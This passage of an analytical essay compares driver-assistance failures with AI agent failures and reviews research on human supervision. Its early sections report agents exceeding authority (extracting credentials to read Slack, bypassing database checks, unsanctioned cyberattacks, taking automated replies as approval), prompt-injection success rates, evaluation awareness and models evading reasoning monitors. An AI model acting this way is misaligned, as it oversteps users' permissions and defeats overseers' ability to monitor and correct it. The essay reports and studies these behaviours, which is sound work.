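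In an external test, Gray Swan, a company that develops tools for attacking AI systems, tried 1,810 selected attacks on agents that were writing code, using software tools or operating a computer. The attacks aimed to cause harm such as data theft and unauthorised payments. OpenAI reports that, with up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one succeeded was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

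The failure rate fell about eighteenfold on OpenAI's internal test and about threefold on Gray Swan's. The tests differ in kind, so the results need not match, but Gray Swan's is probably closer to what a user faces. OpenAI's test draws on the same family of attacker that it uses in training, and a model is likely to do best against attackers it has trained against. Unlike the low sun that can make a car's cameras fail, a real attacker can also retry and will concentrate on whatever works.

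David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted assistant that an outsider can trick into using its powers for them. He advises designers who give a model tools to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

Prompt injection is the clearest accepted failure of the three. Its cause is publicly known and the developers expect it to continue, but they release agents anyway, arguing that each model is more robust than the last. OpenAI calls Astra its "most robust model to prompt injection to date", which is probably true, but attackers still have a workable method.

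### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent can also do damage without any outside attacker. OpenAI trains its models to try different strategies when one fails, which helps them get past bugs but can also lead them to look for a way around a missing permission. OpenAI attributes most such behaviour in coding to eagerness to finish the task and to a permissive reading of instructions, "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited".

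OpenAI gives examples from a simulation in which it replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with the new model, Astra. In one, the user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret credential from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, without asking. In another, the user asked it to add fake accounts to a test workspace. When the normal method rejected the request, Astra tried to write the accounts directly into the database.

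Serious cases of this sort were rare. OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 34 of Astra's tasks, about one in 1,600, and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for actions that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. However, it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's other tests of whether a model respects limits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra did worse than Sol in a different setting. Before Astra's release, AISI tested it on difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises. AISI set up the exercises so that internet access appeared to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models imitated the network, and no real systems were within reach. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous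 cyber activity.

In these conditions, Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2 percent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning or access barrier at work | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
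| Attacked an off-limits service planted in a hard cyber exercise | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended harmful outcome in office tasks, under rules on when to ask the user | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Drew a serious flag in replayed coding tasks | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completed an attack on outside software in a simulated cyber exercise | AISI, reported by Help Net Security | 6.3% | 29.2% |

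OpenAI designed most of these tests to be difficult and ran several without its usual safeguards, so the percentages do not describe everyday use. Comparing the models is more informative, though which model does better depends on the test. Part of the rise in AISI's test may reflect skill, since a more capable model is more likely to finish an attack it starts. But skill is unlikely to explain all of it, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity in general more often than the older models.

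In results that AISI supplied for the system card, Astra carried out such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The drop fits OpenAI's diagnosis that its models assume they may do what their instructions don't forbid. It also means that clear instructions prevent most of this behaviour, though not all. AISI's later headline rate is higher than either of these rates, so AISI probably changed the set-up or the counting in between.

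Astra often asked for permission before acting, which the older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement and sometimes took that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The main doubt about the test is whether Astra behaved as it would outside a simulation. It often considered that its surroundings might be fake and sometimes correctly spotted errors in them. If it attacked only when it had rightly concluded that nothing was real, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do on real networks. AISI thinks the behaviour could occur outside a simulation, partly because of earlier incidents, in some of which models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated and then went beyond their limits.

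A developer who discounts bad test results because the model suspected a test must also discount the good ones. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, also examined Astra before release. In 50.6 percent of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Given this and its limited time for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

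OpenAI released Astra on two main grounds: it had found the model more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions, and it had added monitoring of all external use in which the model operates tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model's good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. It also reports that monitoring had become less dependable, because Astra was better at controlling the written reasoning that the monitors read and less likely to include incriminating information in it. That finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade the monitors. Even so, monitoring was a weaker ground for releasing Astra than it would have been for its predecessor.

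Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI evidently has a limit on how much overstepping it will accept in a released model, and GPT-6 Astra was within it.

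Overstepping is therefore an accepted failure too, although the case is less clear-cut. OpenAI knew of it, because the card it published with the model included AISI's early results. It also recurs in real systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation in July. In a separate AISI exercise with live internet access, agents exceeded what the institute had authorised 19 times. OpenAI says two of those events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the others involved a different developer's models.

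Each incident can take a new form, and AISI says that finding failures earlier models did not show remains an unsolved technical problem. A developer could therefore describe each new incident as unforeseen, much as the robotaxi company did after its car dragged a pedestrian. The exact sequence of events may well be unforeseeable, but OpenAI has described in print the general hazard of an agent that treats a barrier as a problem to solve.

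### Falling rates and the benefits of release

Developers can fairly reply that the new model is safer on most measures than the one it replaces, so withholding it would leave users with the worse model. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded about a third as often against Astra as against GPT-5.6 Sol, and harmful outcomes in office tasks fell by more than half. People who switch to Astra gain protection as well as ability, much as drivers gained protection against rear-end crashes from emergency braking even though it could not detect crossing trucks.

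Users also gain a great deal from the work these models do. OpenAI presents GPT-6.2 Astra as a tool for complex professional projects such as financial models and scientific work, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results at lower cost. Those are a seller's claims, but the broader point has some measured support. On a test of tasks for clinicians, Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5. A model that sometimes fabricates may still save a careful professional hours if checking an answer takes less time than producing it.

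The reply relies on comparing a model with its predecessor, which can show that the new one is better but not whether the old one was good enough. Harm also depends on how much people use a model. A company that moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra and then gave its agents three times as many tasks would expect a larger number of serious oversteps, despite the lower rate. Each overstep could also do more harm, because Astra is the first model that OpenAI has classed as having critical cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

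Not all the rates have fallen. Results on AISI's test got worse, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had become easier to talk out of their refusals, so it adjusted how they respond to high-risk requests. Mowshowitz reads the unchanged alignment scores as a sign that alignment has worsened, since he expects tests to mislead more as models get better at recognising them. That reading is pessimistic, but OpenAI did find that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had.

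David C notes that attacks on databases through web pages peaked around 2010 and are now rare, after a decade of breaches pushed programmers towards better defaults. Those programmers had a complete fix available and were slow to use it. No complete fix is known for prompt injection, so he advises that a language model may not suit a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. A developer that releases a general-purpose model leaves that judgement to each customer, who usually knows less about the weakness than the developer does.

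## Whether cars are a fair comparison for general-purpose AI

Researchers disagree about what automated driving can teach people who build or regulate other kinds of AI. Missy Cummings and Gary Marcus see self-driving cars as an early example of how machine-learning systems fail. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite them as evidence that dangerous uses of AI spread slowly and that careless companies do badly. All four wrote mostly about self-driving cars, but the longest record of accepted failures comes from cars that a person is supposed to supervise.

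### Cars as an early warning

Cummings directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and joined NHTSA as a safety adviser in late 2021. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023), she argues that driving software and the models behind chatbots rest on the same principle. Both use training data to make statistical guesses, whether about the next turn of the wheel or the next word. Small changes in the input can therefore alter the result. A car may behave differently on the same stretch of road as the angle of the sun changes, and a chatbot may answer differently when the user reorders the words of a question.

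She draws five lessons, which she also applies to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker" in her slides *Deploying AI*. First, automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer. Second, failures are hard to predict. Third, estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgement when information is missing. Fourth, models need maintenance as the world changes. Fifth, a failure can spread well beyond the machine. She describes a driver whose car got stuck among 20 robotaxis from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, after they had lost contact with their operations centre.

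Cummings also warns regulators that carmakers tend to excuse bad technology and blame people for misusing it. This is the part of her argument most relevant to accepted failures, and it would hold even if driver assistance and general-purpose AI had little in common. One of her technical claims, that language models could not assess whether their own estimates were good enough, now looks too strong given later evidence that larger models carry usable signals of uncertainty. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she argues more modestly that these models can answer the same question differently each time and that fields such as medicine, transport and defence underestimate the risk.

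*Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, by the cognitive scientist Marcus, emphasises edge cases, unusual situations that a system's training examples do not cover. Marcus wrote it in August 2023, days after California allowed Cruise and Waymo to run robotaxis throughout San Francisco at all hours. Within a week of that decision, one car had got stuck in concrete and ten others had stalled in a busy street. He expected similar trouble from automated doctors, virtual assistants and home robots, "probably for years to come".

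Waymo's later record counts against the strongest version of this argument. Its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo did this by limiting where the cars go, but they still meet edge cases there. In spring 2026 some drove past ramp-closure signs or between cones into closed parts of freeways, and the company recalled about 4,000 vehicles. Sullivan (2026), in *As AI enteres the real world, it's going to crash*, objects that highway construction is hardly rare.

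Waymo (2026) says its models benefit from the same scaling laws as language models, improving with more data and computing power. But it also sees a difference, warning that a single network that turns raw images directly into steering commands can fail in ways nobody can explain. Waymo has a commercial interest in people believing that newcomers cannot catch up simply by using better AI.

In Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, Steven Shladover, an engineer who has worked on automated transport for more than 50 years, rejects the technical comparison because he sees fundamental differences between arranging words into sentences and driving on public roads, where mistakes can kill bystanders. He wants driving software to meet much higher standards than language models in desktop and phone apps. Cummings made a similar distinction in 2023, writing that a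 language model may give you nonsense but a self-driving car can kill you. That distinction is less clear now that developers connect models to email accounts and live computer systems.

### Cars as a reason for optimism

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan and his co-author Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, partly because organisations are slow to trust new systems with consequential tasks. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Driving systems improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets cars drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. But that loop has taken more than two decades because each step has to be safe enough to try on real streets.

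Their second argument compares four companies. Waymo expanded cautiously, shared information voluntarily and had the best safety results, while Cruise expanded faster and had worse results. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and critics often accuse Tesla of using its customers as test subjects. Uber had to sell its unit, and Cruise closed. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that "market success has been strongly correlated with safety" and that safety helped cause the success. They partly credit regulators, who could revoke a company's licence at any time.

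Four companies are too few to prove much about markets, so the argument depends heavily on how Cruise failed. In the crash Koopman and Widen discuss, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet as it pulled over in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Cruise did not give California's Department of Motor Vehicles a complete and timely report, and the department withdrew the company's permission to carry passengers without a driver. An internal review then found serious problems. According to Shladover, Cruise had no chief safety officer and no effective system for managing safety, unlike the other leading robotaxi developers. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that Cruise paid the woman roughly $10 million and that California fined the company after concluding it had been less than truthful. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

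The outcome fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but the market on its own appears to have done little to bring it about. Cruise had a poor record well before that October. In June 2022 one of its cars stopped halfway through a left turn because it had wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would also turn. The two collided, and people in both were hurt. In March 2023 another Cruise car ran into the articulated bus that its software had partly ignored. California still let the company expand that August. Cruise's decline began when it had an especially shocking crash and gave an incomplete report to an agency that could take away its permit.

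Partial automation is a harder test of the argument. Tesla did not need a permit to sell Autopilot, and sales continued after the deaths at Williston and Delray Beach and throughout the federal investigation that followed. Tesla does trail Waymo in driverless taxis, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. They left open how much its attitude to safety would eventually hurt it. But for ten years, many people bought a product that Tesla knew had dangerous gaps.

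Having a person in the driver's seat probably explains much of this. A robotaxi company cannot blame a customer in the back seat, so it has to satisfy a regulator before it starts. A company selling partial automation can start straight away and leave responsibility with the buyer. Safety concerns slowed deployment mainly where the maker had nobody to share the blame with. General-purpose AI is closer to partial automation, since US developers need no licence to release a model and usually tell users to check its output.

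Other critics doubt that AI will spread slowly. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claim that safety concerns will hold back adoption for decades. Software development gives the critics some support. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan agrees that AI now writes most code, but stresses that human engineers still decide what to build and are responsible for the result. He could add that his theory predicts quick adoption where mistakes do little harm, but coding agents often have access to passwords and working systems, so their mistakes are not always minor.

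Narayanan and Kapoor revised part of their position after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they admit they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and paid too little attention to harm that occurs while a company is still developing and testing a model. They believe known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the break-in. They want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how those companies govern themselves. They also maintain that much of their original view has held up, since the agents' behaviour became public while it was still far from causing serious harm. Their concession brings them closer to Cummings, who wrote in 2023 that AI companies should not be left to police themselves.

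### Differences that matter before release

Engineers can write an operational design domain for a driving system, but nobody can write one for a general-purpose model. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains why this matters to safety engineers, who normally assess a product in the setting where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it can apply to frail residents. If the robot works in a factory, the most important safeguard may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy. Frontier developers mostly test general capabilities, such as whether a model could help with a cyberattack, and give much less attention to the setting where people will use the model.

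Car suppliers face a small version of this problem when they design components before they know which vehicle will use them. McDermid and colleagues found the analysis difficult even for an electric motor, which might drive a single wheel or a whole axle. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so its failures are much harder to foresee. Still, a company that builds a product on the model knows its own setting and can test there. Such tests are worthwhile even for narrow systems. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a sepsis prediction tool whose inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It appeared accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

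People also try to make AI models fail, for example through prompt injection, but they rarely do this to cars. Misuse by the user is even harder to prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a criminal who asks a model for a persuasive email. The model cannot distinguish marketing from fraud in this case, so the two would rely more on email filters and browser protections than on training the model to refuse. They also concede, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption does not protect against them.

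On the whole, AI's known weaknesses are more serious than those of cars because people deliberately try to exploit them. But developers have the advantage that they can hire attackers or automate the attacks, and run thousands of attempts against a model before release without endangering anyone.

Driving also has a measured human baseline. Shladover calculates from NHTSA's figures that Americans have one fatal crash in about 3.6 million hours of driving and one injury crash in about 61,000 hours, so regulators can ask whether a driverless car does better. In *Death by AI*, the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that AI products should also be compared with the alternatives, and that people give too much weight to vivid failures, such as the robotaxi that killed a popular San Francisco cat. His point is sound where somebody has measured the alternative, but nobody has comparable figures for most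 of what people do with a chatbot, and it is often unclear what the alternative would have been. A user who asks a model for medical advice might otherwise have seen a doctor, searched the web or done nothing.

McDermid and colleagues note that safety engineers may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours or operations, while attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards succeeded tens of percent of the time in the tests they reviewed. Rates have since fallen, but the 0.21 percent of attacks that succeeded in OpenAI's own prompt-injection test of GPT-6 Astra is still 2,100 in a million. These attack rates are not directly comparable with the engineers' targets, because few ordinary tasks involve an attack. McDermid and colleagues say that whether such rates are acceptable depends on how people use the model. Without a baseline, both a developer's claim of safety and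 a critic's claim of danger are harder to prove.

### Differences that matter after a failure

A car crash is visible and happens in one place, so police can attend and investigators can examine the wreck and the car's data. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is one reason safety improved faster in transport than in social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the platforms cause. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. An invented fact in a business report may go unnoticed, and if it influences a decision, people may never trace the error to the model. The harm can also spread far from where it began. Kapoor and Narayanan mention agents that attacked a shared software repository and tried to upload malicious code, which could have reached many programmers who had never used the agents.

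This difference weakens the pressure that eventually forced changes in cars. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can record everything the model does and may be able to reconstruct an incident in more detail than a crash investigator could. Outsiders benefit only if the developer shares the records.

Copying an AI system spreads its flaws, but it can also let one correction fix every copy. Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, while cars running the same software share its flaws. Waymo recorded 13 incidents in Phoenix and San Francisco before the construction-zone recall covered thousands of cars, and one correction could fix them all. Copies of a general-purpose model also share its flaws, including copies inside other companies' products. McDermid and colleagues add that two supposedly different models trained on the same data are likely to have similar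 limitations. If a developer uses one model to check another, both may miss the same problem.

A developer that keeps a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) on its own servers can correct a flaw by replacing or withdrawing the model for every user at once. This is easier than updating cars whose owners must install the software. But some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and they cannot call back the copies. A carmaker can at least contact the registered owner of a car with an unrepaired defect. Narayanan and Kapoor still defend open models, arguing that wide access prevents a few companies from gathering too much power.

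Developers replace AI models far faster than carmakers replace cars. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, while NHTSA's main Autopilot investigation lasted 32 months. Fast replacement means that a known weakness need not stay in use for long, but also that safety evidence goes out of date quickly. An investigator working at NHTSA's pace would report on a model that the developer had already replaced several times. Carmakers have traditionally focused their safety work on the single decision of whether to put the product on sale. McDermid and colleagues point out that AI developers must reassess their models continually, partly because users can adapt them after release.

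### Justifying a known failure

None of these differences explains why a company keeps selling something it knows can fail. One explanation is that people get used to a hazard that has not hurt them yet. The software developer Simon Willison calls this "normalization of deviance", a term often applied to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. He quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who describes organisations that stop checking a model's actions because "it worked last time". A driver can become complacent in the same way after a thousand uneventful miles on Autopilot, and so can the company that reviews those miles. This complacency does not depend on what the software is or how it works.

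Carmakers and AI companies also face similar commercial pressure. Shladover accuses Tesla and Cruise of bringing Silicon Valley's habit of "moving fast and breaking things" to public roads, and Kapoor and Narayanan use almost the same phrase for AI companies. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told the US Senate in February 2026 that the best proxy for the safety of automated vehicles is the trustworthiness of the companies behind them (Stanford CIS, 2026). If he is right, the way carmakers defended known weaknesses is useful evidence of how other companies may behave under similar incentives.

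Failures in driver assistance are not evidence that an AI developer's defence is false. A lawyer with an afternoon to check a list of court cases has a much better chance of catching a mistake than a driver with two seconds to notice a truck, so supervision that failed on the highway might work in an office. Each defence depends on facts that somebody can check for the particular product, such as whether the supervisor is watching and has time to act.

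## Why human supervisors miss the failures they are there to catch

The argument from supervision works only if the supervisor notices a failure and corrects it in time. Psychologists doubted that people could do this reliably long before self-steering cars were on sale. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how engineers automate an industrial plant because the automatic system does the job better than a person, then ask a human operator to check that the system is doing it properly.

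### Why attention falls as automation improves

People are poor at vigilance, the sustained watching for something that hardly ever happens. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 research, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log of readings was a traditional way to hold their attention, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

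Experience makes the problem worse, because operators stop checking a system that has worked acceptably for a long time, a habit researchers call automation complacency. The habit is partly sensible, since checking takes effort and every uneventful hour is some evidence that the system is reliable. But that evidence is weak when failures are rare. Suppose one driving system makes a dangerous mistake every 100,000 miles on average and another makes one every million miles. After 1,000 miles, about 99 percent of drivers using the worse system will have seen no dangerous mistake, compared with 99.9 percent of those using the better one. Almost none of them can tell from experience which system they have.

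A supervisor who notices a problem still needs time to understand it. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system acts on very little information. A driver who looks up from a phone has a few seconds to find the other cars, work out what their own car is doing and decide whether it is about to do something wrong.

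Takeovers also tend to come at bad moments. An automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. By then the operator may be out of practice, and handling an unusual fault takes more skill than normal operation does.

Some errors are hard to catch however closely the supervisor watches. Bainbridge argues that if a company uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, nobody can verify the computer's decisions as it makes them, and the supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She was writing about plant computers, but a manager reading a financial model that an AI agent built in a few minutes is in much the same position.

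Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies of trained operators. Drivers know how to drive very well but have less training in supervision, so we need evidence from cars to show how far her argument applies to them.

### How much harm gets past the supervisor

The harm that a supervised system does depends on how often it makes errors and how many of them the supervisor catches:

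harm per task = error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose a system makes an error in 1 task out of 100, and its supervisor, who sees errors regularly, catches 95 percent of them. In 10,000 tasks the system makes 100 errors, and 5 get through. The developer then releases a version that makes an error in only 1 task out of 1,000. The supervisor relaxes and catches 40 percent. The new version makes a tenth as many errors, 10 in 10,000 tasks, but 6 get through, one more than before.

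These numbers are invented, and small changes in them reverse the result:

| System | Errors in 10,000 tasks | Share caught | Harms in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| Newer version, supervisor relaxes | 10 | 40% | 6 |
| Newer version, supervisor relaxes less | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Newer version, supervisor as alert as before | 10 | 95% | 0.5 |
| Much better version, nobody watching | 4 | 0% | 4 |

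Improving a system reduces the number of errors that get past the supervisor whenever the error rate falls by a larger factor than the share of missed errors rises. In the example, the error rate falls tenfold but the share missed rises twelvefold, from 5 to 60 percent, so more errors get through. If the new version made fewer than 5 errors in 10,000 tasks, fewer would get through even if the supervisor caught none of them, because 5 already got past the old version's attentive supervisor.

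The same drop in the share of errors caught also raises harm proportionally more when supervision is good. A fall from 95 to 90 percent doubles the harm, while a fall from 20 to 15 percent raises it by only about 6 percent, because most errors were already getting through.

The formula assumes that all errors are equally harmful and equally easy to spot, and that people give the system the same number of tasks, but these assumptions may be wrong. A better model may make subtler mistakes, so that even an alert supervisor would catch a smaller share of them, and people tend to give more work to a system they trust. The formula also leaves out the harm supervisors cause by overriding correct decisions. A developer could test whether its product resembles the example by measuring both the error rate and the share of errors caught, but developers mostly report the error rate in their system cards.

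### Drivers who had time to act

During its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA estimated how long drivers had to react before they crashed. It studied 143 frontal crashes from early 2018 to August 2022, and 109 of them had enough data to estimate when an attentive driver would first have seen the hazard. In 59 of those 109, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of the 59 it was visible for at least ten. A car travelling at 65 mph covers about 475 feet in five seconds. Only 8 of the 109 hazards came into view less than two seconds before the crash.

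NHTSA could identify what the driver did in 135 incidents. In 82 percent of them, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and in 78 percent the same was true of steering. The drivers had met Tesla's criteria for paying attention, so meeting those criteria did not mean they were ready to act. The agency found crashes with late or missing reactions across every version of Tesla's hardware.

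NHTSA also criticised a design choice in Autopilot that made it harder for drivers to stay involved. Autopilot resisted a driver's attempts to adjust the steering, and steering harder switched the automatic steering off, so drivers had to either leave the steering alone or take it over completely. The other makers' systems that the agency tested allowed the driver's correction and then resumed steering automatically.

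These findings are strong evidence that the drivers who crashed were not supervising, and that many of them had time to react. They do not show how often drivers in general fail to supervise, because a driver who sees the truck and brakes leaves no crash to investigate. Even if drivers dealt with 999 hazards out of 1,000, the crash files would contain only the one they missed. A carmaker can fairly object that its critics count only the drivers' failures.

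Carmakers could partly answer the question, since cars can record each time a driver takes over. But drivers take over for many reasons, and a log does not show which takeovers prevented a crash. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes that there is little research on why drivers switch off Autopilot and FSD, and that most studies of disengagements have relied on technical data from the vehicles.

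An experiment avoids this problem because every supervisor can face the same failure and researchers can count the successes too. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports such experiments on a test track. In the part that resembles Level 2 driving, 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The car ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, much as happened with the fire truck in Culver City. Fifty-five drivers avoided the object and 21, or 28 percent, hit it.

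The drivers who crashed were looking at the object. Reminders kept drivers looking ahead with their hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented the crashes. The researchers concluded that the drivers who crashed had not understood that they needed to act. *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020), a presentation by a Volvo Cars researcher, reports that only drivers with high trust in the system crashed.

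The result supports the objection in part, since most drivers did step in when the car failed. But missing more than a quarter of hazards after the car had performed well for only half an hour is a poor rate for a safeguard whose failure can kill. The miss rate on the road could be lower, because some people on a test track may assume that the researchers will not let them hit anything dangerous, and a garbage bag does not look very threatening. It could also be higher, because drivers on the road have months to build the trust that these drivers acquired in 30 minutes.

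The experiment also complicates the usual explanation that drivers miss failures because they aren't paying attention. An alarm or a camera that checks where drivers are looking might save a distracted driver, but it would do less for one who sees the obstacle and expects the car to deal with it.

### Weeks and months of use

Studies that follow drivers for longer suggest that their attention does fall. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, lent people cars with partial automation and recorded their behaviour. In a study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. Once they were used to the lane centring, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off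 the wheel as when they drove manually.

A later study compared three groups of drivers, 29 volunteers in all, using Pilot Assist. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that one group was distracted more than 30 percent of the time throughout the month. That group's attention was poor from the start, so it did not decline from week to week. Ian Reagan, an IIHS scientist, could not say whether software changes caused the differences between the groups, but all three were more distracted when using Pilot Assist.

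IIHS also gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles, according to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024). They typically responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the steering wheel. Quartz reports that between the first week and the fourth, first reminders became 26 percent more common and escalated warnings 64 percent less common. The drivers were learning to respond quickly enough to avoid the louder warnings, not to pay more attention. Similarly, Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without noticing the numbers.

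These samples are small, and the drivers were volunteers who knew researchers were recording them. The studies measured distraction and hand position, so they do not show how many drivers would have missed a real hazard. Distraction still matters because drivers can look away for longer than most hazards last. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* cites an earlier study in which drivers who received no reminders looked away from the road for up to 40 seconds while still responsible for supervising the car.

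Some evidence suggests that many drivers keep paying attention when they use partial automation. Drivers who answered an online questionnaire for *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* said they monitored their car most of the time and rarely watched videos or slept, though people tend to overstate how well they drive. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* cites an on-road study that found no substantial difference in attention between manual and partially automated driving.

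In its own interviews, Tesla drivers described growing complacent with Autopilot, including one example of 44 miles without looking up, but not with the early test version of FSD. The most likely reason is that early FSD made mistakes often enough to keep people watching, as in the first row of the table above. If so, drivers should become less attentive as FSD improves.

In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US transportation secretary what NHTSA was doing about Tesla drivers who fall asleep. He cited an NBC News report that had identified 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. NBC also found 13 cases in which California drivers had been fined for this, according to a Russian report, *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом*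 (2026). One California owner admitted sleeping with FSD on and explained that the system had got better.

The videos cannot show how common this is, because people choose what to film and post, and forty-three is a tiny number compared with the millions of cars that have the software. ClubAlfa's *Tesla, automobilisti sorpresi a dormire mentre l'auto continua a viaggiare* notes that the authorities have not confirmed the incidents. Still, the videos suggest that Tesla's attention checks can fail to stop a driver from sleeping, and the owner's explanation is what Bainbridge's argument predicts. About a month after the letter, a Tesla hit the patrol car in Fairfield, and its driver told investigators that he had been asleep.

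### People reviewing AI output

People who review AI output leave even less evidence of their mistakes than drivers do, because a missed hazard usually causes a crash, while a missed invented fact may never be discovered. Researchers can still plant errors and measure how often people catch them.

Anthropic tested how well people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent, which can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and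 about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had a commercial reason to show that human review works badly. The testers worked in a test environment and would probably have been more careful with their own code. The fall from 17 to 5 percent looks like fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 requests may have included a larger share of people who click quickly. Even if careful users caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers did, most would still get through.

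By the formula, the fall in testers' attention during a session matters less than how low it is at the start. Out of 100 dangerous commands, testers would let through about 83 early in a session and 95 late in one. A model that proposed 15 percent fewer dangerous commands would more than make up for the difference. A better model is almost certainly safer here, because testers catch so few dangerous commands even at the start.

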